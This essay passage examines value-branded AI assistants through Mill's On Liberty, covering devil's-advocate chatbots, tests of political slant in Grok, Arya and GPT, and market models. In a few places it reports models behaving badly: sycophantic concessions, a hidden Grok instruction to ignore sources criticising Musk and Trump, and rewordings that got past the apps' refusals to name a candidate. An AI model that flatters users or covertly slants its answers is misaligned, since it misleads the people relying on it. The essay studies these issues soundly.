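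"Knows little" seems too strong, because somebody can have a good reason to keep a promise without having studied the case for breaking it. Mill's claim is more convincing for questions like medical transition, where the conclusion depends on weighing two sets of reasons against each other, since nobody can do that after looking at only one set.

Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* quotes Mill's sentence to support letting users openly choose the political point of view of an assistant's answers, so that the assistant doesn't silently pick one. Joan would then know that she is getting one side, but she would meet Mill's demand only if she sometimes chose the other.

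### Can an assistant be the opponent?

Mill thought it wasn't enough to hear opponents' arguments from one's own teachers, in the teachers' words and with their refutations attached. A person must hear them from people "who actually believe them; who defend them in earnest". If Joan's congruent assistant tells her Pete's three best points, each followed by a rebuttal, it is doing what Mill warned about. A neutral assistant that lists arguments for and against does better, but it isn't defending anything in earnest either.

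A few lines later Mill seems to relax the demand. Where an important truth has no opponents, he says, people must imagine some and give them the strongest arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". The devil's advocate was a Catholic official whose job was to argue against making someone a saint, and he didn't have to believe his own arguments. Later in the chapter Mill wishes teachers would find "some contrivance" to make students face the difficulties of a question as a real opponent would. He names Socratic dialogue and, as an inferior version, the formal disputations of medieval universities.

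An assistant can play devil's advocate unusually well. It can answer Joan's particular reasons, continue when she replies, and do so at any hour. But Mill recommends a devil's advocate for when real opponents are scarce, and on medical transition they are not. Pete would be glad to talk, so by Mill's standard an assistant that imitates him is a substitute for a conversation Joan could have with him.

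How much Joan loses by debating an assistant instead of Pete depends on why Mill wanted opposing views to come from people who believe them. One reason is that believers make the best case, but a model that has learned from thousands of people like Pete may produce better arguments than he does. Mill also wanted the listener to feel the full force of the difficulty, which is harder if she knows that nobody believes what she is hearing. And he asks how anyone can know that a reply is satisfactory if the objectors never get a chance to show that it isn't. Pete can tell Joan that she has misunderstood him, but an assistant playing Pete can only predict whether he would accept her reply, and a sycophantic one may concede a point that he never would.

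Experiments with people give some support to the idea that it matters whether a dissenter is earnest. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two others also preferred a low sum. A third person either agreed or argued for a high sum, sometimes out of real conviction and sometimes because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical and came from a program. Participants then listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted them and separated participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what others had said.

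Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that in their earlier comparison, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think up more support for the view they already held. Their next study compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to hold the assigned view, one known to reject it, and one whose own view was unknown. The authentic dissenter was better than all three at stimulating solutions, judged by number and quality. Even the devil's advocate who held the assigned view did worse, so sincerity may not be enough, perhaps because people discount an objection when they know it was assigned.

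If this carries over to assistants, Joan's own assistant is a poor source of objections when she tells it to argue for Pete, because she asked for them herself. She might do better to use Pete's assistant, which takes his side without her asking and whose makers may believe what it argues. But the studies are limited evidence for this, because they used human dissenters and because producing solutions isn't the same as understanding a moral view.

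Nemeth does think one exercise comes close to real dissent. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes investors who, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong and then have to answer questions about them. Joan could get a memo like that from her assistant in ten seconds, but she would skip the work that seems to make the exercise useful. She could instead write Pete's case herself and ask the assistant what Pete would add.

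### A disagreement tool built on Mill

A group at Oxford has tried to build the contrivance that Mill wanted. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CONSIDER, a prototype that argues with its user about subjects such as abortion, immigration and war. The user first picks a concrete question. One AI agent then asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for her to correct. A second agent uses the summary to draw up an opposing profile, with core values, non-negotiable commitments and a main reason for rejecting her position. A third agent then argues from that profile.

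Fixing the opponent's profile before the conversation helps prevent sycophancy by giving the opponent a stable position to defend. If a single agent invented the opposing view during the conversation, the user's wording could shape it, and she would end up arguing against a simple reversal of her own opinion. *On Liberty* also inspired *MillStone* (2025), which tests whether nine leading models change their stance on debatable issues when given arguments. *MillStone* calls this willingness to change stance open-mindedness. It is a good quality in an adviser, but a devil's advocate shouldn't give up after the first decent reply.

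CONSIDER's third agent also tries to find out what the disagreement is about. With Joan, it might separate the factual question of how many patients regret treatment from the moral question of how much regret is acceptable. After the argument, other models sort the points of agreement from those still in dispute and assess how seriously Joan took the counterarguments.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues follow Mill closely in not counting it as a success when a user becomes more moderate. Other researchers have built chatbots to move people towards the middle of an opinion scale. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered, but she may also have been tired or deferred to a confident chatbot. For Mill, a person who kept her opinion but now understood the case against it would have gained a great deal.

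Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026 and helped to identify its risks, but no one has yet tested whether it benefits users. Because models have political and moral biases, the opponents it invents may seem varied but represent a narrow range of views. Users may treat the exchange as a contest to win. They may also come to prefer it to arguing with people, because a machine doesn't hold grudges. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call this displacement and present CONSIDER as preparation for real conversations. Joan would be using it as Mill would have liked if she practised on it before calling Pete, rather than instead of calling him.

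An assistant can therefore be the skilled devil's advocate that Mill described, and it may supply stronger arguments than most believers could. But it doesn't meet his demand for opponents who sincerely hold the views they defend. Whether a language model believes anything is disputed, but users know that a model that will switch sides on request isn't committed to either.

### Partisans and bystanders

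Near the end of the chapter, Mill concedes that free discussion doesn't cure people of sectarianism and often makes it worse, because they reject a truth more violently when it comes from someone they regard as an opponent. He says the clash of opinions benefits "the calmer and more disinterested bystander", not the passionate partisan.

The concession seems to mean that users who chose a partisan assistant lose less by not hearing the other side. If Joan is a committed campaigner, Mill wouldn't expect an argument with Pete to improve her much. People who use her assistant without sharing her commitment have more to lose. Her teenage nephew might be on the family subscription, or a colleague might use it because their employer picked it. They are the bystanders Mill thought debate would help, and they now hear only one side. Mill thought that quietly suppressing half the truth was a worse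 evil than open conflict between its parts, and that errors harden into prejudices when people listen to only one side.

Joan may be a partisan on medical transition but a bystander on assisted dying, prison sentences or what adult children owe their parents, with no settled opinion on any of them. If she chose her assistant for its stance on medical transition, she also gets its slant on these other questions. She might have welcomed hearing both sides of them, but she has no particular reason to suspect that she is missing one. An assistant that took her side only on questions where she already had one would avoid much of this harm.

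Mill was thinking of public quarrels, in which a partisan has supporters watching. In a private conversation, she might be calmer and have some of the bystander's detachment, though she would still be committed to her side. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues cite research in which people felt less fear of judgment with a chatbot than with another person.

### Time, settled questions and hardened views

Most people have jobs and children and don't have time to hear the best opponent on every moral question. Mill considers the objection that ordinary people needn't be able to answer every clever opponent, so long as experts somewhere can. He replies that even then the experts must meet the objections in their strongest form, so opponents must be free to state them and to say when a reply fails. He compares this division between experts and everyone else to the Catholic practice of his day, which let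 trusted clergy read heretical books but kept most of the laity from reading them.

This reply defends free discussion in society, but it doesn't show that each person must take part. Elsewhere in the chapter Mill sets a more manageable standard for individuals. He says people should be able to defend their beliefs against at least the common objections on subjects where it matters most to be right. Joan could do that for the few questions she feels strongly about. For the rest, she could reasonably rely on an assistant whose makers had consulted serious opponents, and a company with a religious or political outlook could consult them as well as any other. Assistants also make the common objections much quicker to find, so lack of time is a weaker excuse than it was in 1859.

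A second objection is that some opinions, such as the defense of slavery, don't deserve a fresh hearing. Mill largely agrees. He says that as humanity improves, more and more doctrines will pass beyond dispute, and that this is good. But he thinks something is lost when nobody has to defend them any longer, and he wants ways to make up for it. A machine playing devil's advocate seems most useful here. A student can ask it how educated people defended slavery in 1850, and see why they were wrong, without anyone having to find a sincere defender.

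The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* raises a related difficulty. If speech deserves protection because it leads to truth, speech that doesn't lead to truth loses that claim to protection. In *Introduction*, which opens a symposium on Mill, Turner (2021) reports a similar argument by Melina Constantine Bell that bigoted insults do serious harm and bring none of the benefits Mill expected from discussion. On this view, hearing the other side doesn't require listening to abuse from it.

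Being upset by an argument is different from being insulted. Waldron (1987), in *Mill and the value of moral distress*, argues that Mill must have seen such distress as a good, since he valued moral confrontation and wanted to shatter complacency. Mill also remarks that people take offence whenever an attack is hard to answer. It can therefore be hard to tell whether Joan has met an insult or a painful argument, and her assistant's makers have an interest in calling it an insult.

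Other things matter besides understanding. Macleod argues that the chapter covers only how discussion affects knowledge of the truth, and that Mill would sometimes let another good, such as privacy, outweigh that knowledge. If a frightened trans teenager asks an assistant for help, the assistant has good reason to wait before raising Joan's case.

The third objection is that hearing opponents may entrench people in their views. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues list this among the risks of their own tool, because a challenge to an opinion that is part of someone's identity can feel like a personal attack and leave her more convinced. Mill concedes much the same in his remark about partisans. According to Turner, Mill's case depends on what discussion achieves, so evidence that it was stopping people from learning from one another would have mattered to Mill. The encyclopedia article *Mill and Freedom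 of Expression* suggests another reading, in which his argument rests on the ideal of an inquisitive, open-minded person. A defender of that ideal could still want Joan to listen even if listening had bad results on average, but couldn't promise that it would make her wiser.

Entrenchment can also happen for two different reasons. Joan might come away from an argument with Pete more confident because she has found answers to his objections. Mill would approve, since he thought people earn the right to trust their own judgment this way. Or she might be more confident because the argument made her angry and she now thinks Pete is a fool. A survey that measured only her confidence would record the same change in both cases. A better test would be to have her write out Pete's case and ask Pete whether she got it right.

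## What value-branded assistants offer, and how far they differ

Mill's warning applies to Joan only if some company sells an assistant that agrees with her. Several companies advertise such an assistant, but their claims are hard to verify. Two tests of the same assistant placed it on opposite sides of American politics.

### What the makers promise

Grok has the best-known political brand. When Musk's company, xAI, began releasing a test version of Grok 4.20 in early 2026, a spokesperson called it "the only non-woke AI in existence", according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Musk posted screenshots of several assistants answering whether America is on stolen land. ChatGPT and Claude ultimately said yes, Gemini called the answer complex, and Grok said no. Musk complained that the others equivocate, so he was advertising Grok's bluntness as much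 as its conservatism. But he was promoting his own product and chose the question himself, so the screenshots are poor evidence of how the assistants usually behave.

Arya comes from Gab, a far-right social network. Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, complained that every AI system his company had tried was "skewed with a liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview" and urged fellow Christians to enter the "AI arms race", as the Daily Dot reported. Gab describes Arya more mildly as "built with Christian values and conservative principles", a phrase quoted in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

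In Apple's app store, though, Gab AI mostly advertises convenience. One app gives access to GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and others, and its software chooses a model for each request. A customer who came for Gab's values might therefore get an answer from one of the models Torba complained about. Reviewers on the same page do care about the values. One praises Arya for having a Christian moral basis and not trying to please everyone. Another, who had lost his wife and his father within four weeks, was grateful for blunt talk and answers about his faith and prayer life. People who write app reviews aren't typical customers, but he describes a real need, and an assistant that stayed neutral about whether prayer has any point might not have met it.

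Religious assistants aim to meet that need directly. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and ministries, describes in *Our AI Models* how it fine-tuned models for religious users and tested them on about 3,000 questions. It scored the answers for correctness and for agreement with a set of values that includes meaning, purpose and healthy relationships. Magisterium AI, a Catholic assistant, answers from a library of Church documents and cites them. If a Catholic asks it what the Church teaches about IVF, an answer that leaves out the secular case for IVF isn't slanted, because she didn't ask for that case. If she asks whether IVF is wrong, the same answer gives her one side of a dispute, though she may want that, and she knows it is the Church's side.

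Conservative assistants have been around for some time. Fox Business' *New conservative AI chatbot drops, named after President Reagan* described one called GIPPR, whose founder placed it on the centre-right and said he was open to building a chatbot with no bias. No well-known assistant seems to be marketed as progressive, though small ones may exist. Progressives may have less reason to want one if the ordinary assistants already suit them.

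### Ways to give a model an outlook

A company can train a model from scratch on text it approves of. AlphaNeural's *North Air 1* describes a model that its makers built this way "with a Christian worldview". It has 124 million parameters, the numbers that training sets, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2 from 2019. It doesn't carry over another company's choices about values. But a model of that size can't do most of what people now expect from an assistant, and few churches could pay to train a large one.

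Fine-tuning an existing model is much cheaper. Some companies publish their models' parameters, and anyone may copy these "open" models and train them further. Gloo says in an announcement carried by Religion News Service that it copies open models, including ones from Meta and the French company Mistral, onto its own servers and trains them further towards values that the customer can specify. The resulting model is separately trained in the sense that its parameters differ from the original's, but most of its knowledge, and probably many of its moral tendencies, still come from the original.

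The cheapest method is to describe a persona in the system prompt. Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism, reports that Gab AI launched in 2024 with more than 100 personas, including Adolf Hitler. The same model produces each persona from a different description supplied before the conversation, so there is no need to train a separate model for each one.

A persona is also easy to change. In February 2025, Grok users found an instruction telling it to ignore any source that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that an xAI engineer blamed an employee who "thought it would help", and that the company removed the instruction after users complained. Changing the same tendency through training would have taken longer and left no instruction for users to find.

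A company can also limit the sources a model uses without changing the model itself. Truth Search, the assistant on Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on a search product from Perplexity. In a Brookings test, it cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative. Magisterium AI similarly relies on a library of Church documents, but its users know what is in the library.

These methods matter to Joan because she will ask questions that the company didn't foresee. A page of instructions can cover abortion and medical transition, but it won't cover her cousin's drinking or a colleague who takes credit for her work. On those questions, a persona gives the model little more than a general description, so the model falls back on what it learned in training. Fine-tuning is more likely to extend an outlook to new questions because it changes the model's tendencies rather than just adding a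 list of positions, but people have to test whether it succeeds.

Joan may not be able to tell from the brand alone which method she is paying for. Gloo also resells more than 100 models from other companies. Its business customers can take a model's answers directly or pay extra to run them through checks that include "alignment to your values". A church and a secular company could therefore offer assistants that run on the same model with different filters.

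### Brands under test

The Washington Post's test of June 2026 compared six models. Its questions came from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. Schaul put them to the models through the developer interface, the channel by which other companies' software sends requests to a model, with no information about the user and the 30-word limit on answers. The Post then sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. Business Today gives the full split for four of the models, in percent:

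| Model | Only left | Both | Only right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (ChatGPT) | 80 | 17 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40 | 27 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 93 | 0 |

DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments 70 percent of the time, and Arya, Gab's Christian conservative assistant, did so 50 percent of the time. According to The Decoder, Arya gave purely left-leaning answers twelve times as often as purely right-leaning ones. By this measure, Arya was further left than Claude.

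The percentages are based on few answers. GPT-5.5's 3 percent was a single answer, so the set must have had about 30 questions. Grok's 40 percent on the left and 33 percent on the right would then be about twelve and ten answers. Headlines that Grok too leans left therefore depend on a difference of two answers, which a slightly different choice of questions could have reversed. Grok's 33 percent on the right is a more reliable finding, because no other model came close to it.

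Grok also took a purely right-leaning position on trans rights, which matches Musk's publicly stated view. So if Joan picks Grok for its stance on medical transition, she may well get the answer she wants on that subject but left-leaning answers on many others. The Decoder suspects that someone at xAI intervened on this topic in particular. The test results are consistent with this but can't confirm it.

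The biggest contrast in the table is between Gemini and ChatGPT's model, neither of which has a political brand. Giving both sides is also a moral default, and sometimes a strange one. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that conquest could strengthen the American economy. Anyone who thinks wars of conquest are as clearly wrong as slavery would count this answer against Gemini, even though it raises Gemini's score for balance.

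Brookings had tested Arya in 2025 and found nearly the opposite. It gave seven assistants two political quizzes, the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. It asked each question in a new chat, collected three responses and used the most common one. Arya was the most conservative of the seven on both the social and economic questions of the Political Compass, and Pew's quiz placed it in "faith and flag conservative", its furthest-right category. When asked to rate the parties out of 100, Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly all the others refused or gave both 50.

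Gab may have changed the model between the two tests. Brookings also used the paid app, which may carry instructions that the developer interface lacks. Brookings' quiz listed the conservative answer among the choices, so Arya only had to pick it, whereas the Post's questions required it to supply an argument. Gab may have trained Arya to choose a side without replacing the arguments it learned earlier. Arya's picks were also inconsistent, with differing responses to 42.5 percent of Brookings' questions when asked three times, and it sometimes garbled "strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly".

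Truth Search's sources were all conservative, yet the Political Compass placed it on the liberal side of both dimensions, and Pew's quiz put it in the "outsider left". Many of the articles it cited had little to do with the question. When asked about public funding for broadcasters, for example, it cited one article on public broadcasting and two on education. When a model's sources contain nothing relevant, it has to answer from its training, so a list of approved newspapers wasn't enough to make Truth Search conservative.

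Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier study, but Pew's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal". Vetto, a company that evaluates models, produced a different ranking again when it measured whether models stayed neutral through conversations of 26 to 30 messages with a simulated user. Grok 4.3 passed 72 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57 percent, GPT-5.5 34 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most balanced model in the Post's test, only 30 percent. Vetto used other models as judges, and they may have leanings too. Still, these tests measure different kinds of neutrality, and a model might well give both sides in one short answer but give way to a user who keeps pushing for twenty messages.

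Some differences between assistants are also factual rather than moral. If Joan's assistant and Pete's disagree about how many patients regret treatment, one of them may just be wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error.

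The first premise of the worry is therefore true in a limited form. Assistants answer contested questions differently, and some of Grok's differences match its advertising. But branding does not reliably indicate which assistants differ, and Arya's customers could get a strongly conservative assistant or a mildly left-leaning one depending on how they ask.

### Two models and nearly 500 elections

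A study from October 2026 found a far wider gap. Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. Grok named the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT named the Democrat in 97 percent. The two models picked the same candidate in fewer than 10 percent of races, as IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports.

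The prompt told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge, so the figures may overstate their preferences. Suppose a model leans very slightly towards the Democrats' position on health care. Candidates of the same party hold similar positions in most states, so this slight lean tips the answer the same way in race after race, and the model picks Democrats 97 percent of the time. A model with a strong preference for Democrats would produce the same figure, so the study shows that the lean is consistent but not how strong it is.

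Most people wouldn't see these answers, because Convovo used the developer interface, and the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined the same direct question. Parikh replies that simple rewordings got past the refusals in the apps and gave largely the same picks. That shows what a determined user can get, though such answers may be rare in practice. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) asked about 160 people in five states with close Senate races to put election questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. When they asked which candidate suited a stated priority, such as the cost of childcare, ChatGPT named one in 2 of 576 answers before the election. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers when the team asked in the past tense a week after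 the vote. Most of those 34 answers favoured Democrats, as Convovo's did.

In a small follow-up to Convovo's study, Parikh repeated 30 races with web search switched off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, chose the Republican in one and refused in five. Grok, which had preferred Republicans when it could search, refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concludes that GPT's lean is in the model itself, while Grok's comes from what it searches for and where. With search on, Grok had cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of its answers and the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23 percent. It had looked up immigration, taxes and crime, whereas GPT had looked up health care and abortion.

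If Parikh is right, Grok's conservatism on elections works more like Truth Search's than like a separately trained outlook, though with more success. But thirty races is a small sample, and a refusal doesn't show what preference, if any, lies behind it. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* also reports that each request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (the word fragments that models process), which the researchers could neither read nor remove. That is enough for several hundred words of instructions, which might tell Grok how to use its search tool or might concern politics.

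Grok was also more likely than GPT to search for both candidates, which critics of slant should like. GPT sometimes looked up only the Democrat. An assistant can search for both candidates and still make a one-sided recommendation, but on Mill's view the search itself has some value.

Grok's earlier record doesn't suggest a consistent character. In November 2025, the conservative site PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok had recommended Democrats when users showed it sample ballots from Virginia and California. The screenshots annoyed the customers Musk was courting, but there were only a few and users chose which to post, so they can't establish a trend.

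### Why rival models resemble each other

Large language models need so much text that every company draws on the same sources. Brookings points to Reddit, whose users lean left, and to Wikipedia, which Musk and others call "Wokeipedia". The Decoder says Grok may also have learned partly from other chatbots' outputs. If so, Grok would have picked up some of its rivals' moral defaults without xAI choosing them.

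Models' answers can converge even after training, because the models search the same web. Miyazaki and Hall invented profiles of Japanese voters and asked five systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI which party each voter should support, in 36,300 trials. When a profile held left-leaning views, all five systems converged on the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held identical positions on those issues. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the information available about the parties, and they found the same pattern in more powerful models in March 2026. Two of the five systems were versions of Grok, an American brand marketed as anti-woke, and one of them could also search posts on X, but both recommended the same party to left-leaning voters as the other systems did.

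The lean isn't fixed, however. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models came to accept a user's argument during a five-turn debate. The users were simulated people with assigned politics, and each kind argued for both progressive and conservative positions. Four open models from two families accepted arguments from left-leaning users more readily than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position.

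The team then fine-tuned copies of two of the models on 52,304 political articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, xAI's rival encyclopedia. They trained one copy of each model on the Wikipedia versions and the other on the Grokipedia versions. After the Wikipedia training, the smaller model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept a left-leaning user's argument than a right-leaning user's. After the Grokipedia training, it was 1.2 points less likely. For the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points after the Wikipedia training and 0.1 after the Grokipedia training.

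Since the two copies differed only in which encyclopedia they were trained on, the text must have caused the change. A small company could do the same. But the training mostly removed the left lean and did little to create a right one, and it had less effect on the larger model. The experiment also measured only whose arguments a model accepts, which is one part of slant, and Elbouanani and colleagues warn that it doesn't reproduce Grok. A maker who wants an assistant that reasons from conservative premises on every subject would probably need to do more than train it on an encyclopedia.

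### When it pays to sell slant

In *The Market for News* (2005), the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer study a similar question about newspapers. They assume that readers dislike slant in itself but also like to see their beliefs confirmed. If readers cared only about accuracy, no newspaper would gain by slanting its reports. When readers also want confirmation, how newspapers slant their reports depends on whether readers agree with each other.

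In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of newspapers, when all readers share a belief, every paper slants towards it, and competition lowers the price without making the news more accurate. When readers disagree, two papers divide the readers between them. The papers take positions beyond those of their most extreme readers, because the further apart they are, the less they have to compete on price. Someone who reads both can offset one slant against the other and get closer to the truth than if all readers shared a belief. Mullainathan and Shleifer therefore think diversity among readers does more for accuracy than competition. But the benefit goes to people who read both papers, and most readers in the model buy only one.

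In another 2010 paper, *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro tested the demand side. They searched speeches in Congress for phrases that one party used much more than the other, such as "death tax," the Republican term for what Democrats called the estate tax. They then counted those phrases in more than 400 American daily newspapers. Papers in Republican areas used more of the Republican phrases. Readers' politics explained about a fifth of the variation in slant, and who owned the paper explained far less. A chain that owned papers in Utah and Massachusetts let each paper's language reflect local politics.

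Musk's own views may matter more than a newspaper owner's, because he may be under less pressure to sell customers what they want. A city newspaper had local readers with a known average opinion, whereas one version of Grok goes to users everywhere, so local demand can't correct its owner in the same way. Musk also announced that he would fix Grok's answer about Western civilization, and then changed it. But an assistant, unlike a printed newspaper, can adapt to each user.

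A value-branded assistant also needs enough demand to cover its costs. Newspapers with different slants could buy the same presses and report the same football results, but some companies' AI models are much better than others at practical tasks such as fixing spreadsheets. Customers want an assistant that does these tasks well, in addition to having opinions that suit them.

### Two assistants on a line

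An invented example, based on a model economists have used since Harold Hotelling's work in 1929, shows how much a difference in quality matters. Users are spread evenly along a line from 0, the most progressive outlook, to 1, the most conservative. Two assistants, at 0.2 and 0.8, have the same price. Users dislike an assistant whose outlook differs from their own, and each unit of distance lowers its value to them by 10. If the two assistants are equally good, a user at 0.5 has no preference, because she is 0.3 away from both and the distance lowers the value of each by 3. Each assistant then gets half the users.

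Now let the first assistant be better at everything else by an amount worth 4. A user at position x, somewhere between the two assistants, finds them equally attractive when

4 − 10(x − 0.2) = −10(0.8 − x),

which gives x = 0.5 + 4/20 = 0.7. It is easy to check. A user at 0.7 is 0.5 away from the first assistant and 0.1 from the second, so they cost her 5 and 1. The difference of 4 exactly cancels the first assistant's better quality. Everyone to her left takes the first, including many people who are closer in outlook to the second.

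| Quality gap | Indifferent user | Share of the second assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 6 | everyone from 0.8 to 1 | nobody strictly prefers it |

At a gap of 6, all of the second assistant's remaining users become indifferent between the two assistants, and at any larger gap they all leave. The assistants are 0.6 apart, so the second can be at most 0.6 closer to anyone, an advantage worth 6. Someone at 1 loses 8 to distance with the first assistant and 2 with the second, while someone at 0.8 loses 6 and 0, so the difference is 6 for both. This sudden collapse comes from assuming that every unit of distance matters equally. If each additional unit mattered more than the last, the people at 1 would be the last to leave.

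A small maker with a worse model can protect itself by taking a more extreme position. At position 1, it is 0.8 from its rival and can survive any quality gap below 8. With a gap of 7, it keeps 5 percent of users there but would have none at 0.8. With a gap of 4, though, moving from 0.8 to 1 cuts its share from 30 percent to 20. The example therefore predicts that value-branded assistants with weak models will either be extreme or disappear, and that moderate ones need a good model. A small maker could also cut its price, since a discount worth 2 cancels a quality gap of 2, but it may not be able to afford that for long.

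An open model changes the maker's position much more than either of these. If the maker's own model would leave a gap of 7 and a strong open model leaves a gap of 1, the maker can use the open model, stay at 0.8 and take 45 percent of users. Other makers can copy the same open model, so groups that could never pay for a large model of their own, such as a religious denomination, might each support an assistant that shares their outlook. This is the best economic reason to expect a value-sorted market with many real choices. The small makers would depend on larger companies continuing to give strong models away.

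The open model also has its own lean. Suppose it pulls the product from 0.8 to 0.5 despite the fine-tuning. Conservative customers would stay, because a user at 0.8 still prefers an assistant at 0.5 to one at 0.2. The maker also gains people from the middle, and its share rises to 60 percent. It loses customers only if somebody else offers an equally good assistant at 0.8, which would take everyone beyond 0.65. Until that happens, an assistant can sell as conservative while being only somewhat less progressive than the leading product. That might be how Arya keeps customers despite its results in the Post's test. It would also explain the lack of a well-known progressive brand, since the leading assistants are already at 0.2 and a newcomer on that side would have little to offer.

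Users may not know where on the line each assistant stands, though all this assumes they do. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) showed each of 162 people a web page that accurately described, oversold or undersold one of six models, then had them use that model for three tasks. The description still affected people's ratings after they had used the model. The pages made claims about ability, not values. Joan would notice if her conservative assistant sounded like Pete on medical transition, but on prison sentences, where she has no settled opinion, she has only the brand to go by.

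## Whether people choose an assistant that shares their values

Even if an assistant with Joan's outlook is available, she will choose it only if she prefers it to ChatGPT, which she may already use at work. The worry's second premise is that people choose the assistant that agrees with them, and the third is that they then consult little else. Most of the evidence about choice comes from fact-checking, where people have had to pick between AI systems with visibly different politics.

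### A left bot and a right bot

The closest experiment is in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* by He, Horne and Nevo (2026), who built two fact-checking bots on the same model, GPT-5.1. One bot could search only left-leaning news sites and was instructed to convey left-leaning principles, while the other had right-leaning sites and principles. Each had to open with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, cite at least three articles from its own side's outlets and, if possible, also cite a professional fact-checker such as Snopes.

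The study that tested choice had 293 American adults, recruited from a sample that matched the population by age, gender and party. Each person rated how much they trusted eight recent political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then picked one of two bots, questioned it about all eight headlines and rated the headlines again. The menu listed examples of the outlets each bot would use, such as The Guardian, MSNBC and Mother Jones for one, and Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax for the other. It didn't call either bot liberal or conservative.

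Among liberals, 88.8 percent picked the left bot, while 64.2 percent of conservatives picked the right one. Moderates, who had no side to favour, still picked the left bot 75.4 percent of the time, perhaps because they thought its outlets were more reliable. Compared with moderates, liberals were only 13 percentage points more likely to pick the left bot, while conservatives were 40 points less likely. So the liberal result is probably weaker evidence that people choose by values than it first appears, and the conservative result is stronger because conservatives chose against what most other people preferred, though more than a third of them still picked the left bot.

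The experiment didn't offer a neutral bot, so we can't tell from the percentages which bot people would most have wanted. Suppose that out of 100 conservatives, 60 would most like a neutral bot, 30 the right-leaning bot and 10 the left-leaning bot. Without a neutral bot, 34 of those 60 might choose the right-leaning bot and 26 the left-leaning one. Then 64 people would choose the right-leaning bot, as in the experiment, although only 30 wanted it most. These numbers are invented, and the real first preferences could be very different.

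Participants trusted the bots they chose a good deal. When a bot correctly called a true headline true, trust in the headline rose by 1.09 points on average, and when it correctly called a false one false, trust fell by 0.85. Wrongly calling a true headline false lowered trust by 1.02 points, an effect about as large as that of a correct verdict. Wrongly calling a false headline true raised trust by only 0.27.

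In a companion study, He and colleagues had 412 people use both bots in random order, so everyone used one from the other political side. Verdicts changed trust in headlines by similar amounts in this study, and a bot's politics made little difference except for true headlines that favoured the other party. A conservative who read a true headline that was good for Democrats gained less trust in it from a bot she saw as far to her left than from one she saw as closer to the middle. He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines.

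People therefore seem willing to accept a correction from a bot they wouldn't have picked, which gives hope that an assistant can persuade users who don't share its values. The conservatives who picked the right-leaning bot believed it even though it was slightly less accurate, correctly labelling 80 to 86 percent of true headlines, compared with 88 to 91 percent for the left-leaning bot.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

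On Musk's social network X, anyone can ask whether a post is true by tagging Grok or the rival bot from the AI search company Perplexity. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 such requests in English from February to September 2025, 7.6 percent of all requests to the two bots. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

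This looks like the sorting that the second premise predicts, and it happened without a researcher choosing the options. But the requests are public, so asking Grok under a liberal's post can also be a way to take a side in front of an audience. Joan has no audience when she's at home asking her assistant about medical transition.

The two bots gave the same verdict on 52.6 percent of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6 percent, one called the claim true and the other called it false, so a person's choice of bot would have reversed the answer. On the remaining third, they disagreed less sharply. Some of this disagreement may have nothing to do with politics, because human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64 percent of the time on a sample of 100 posts.

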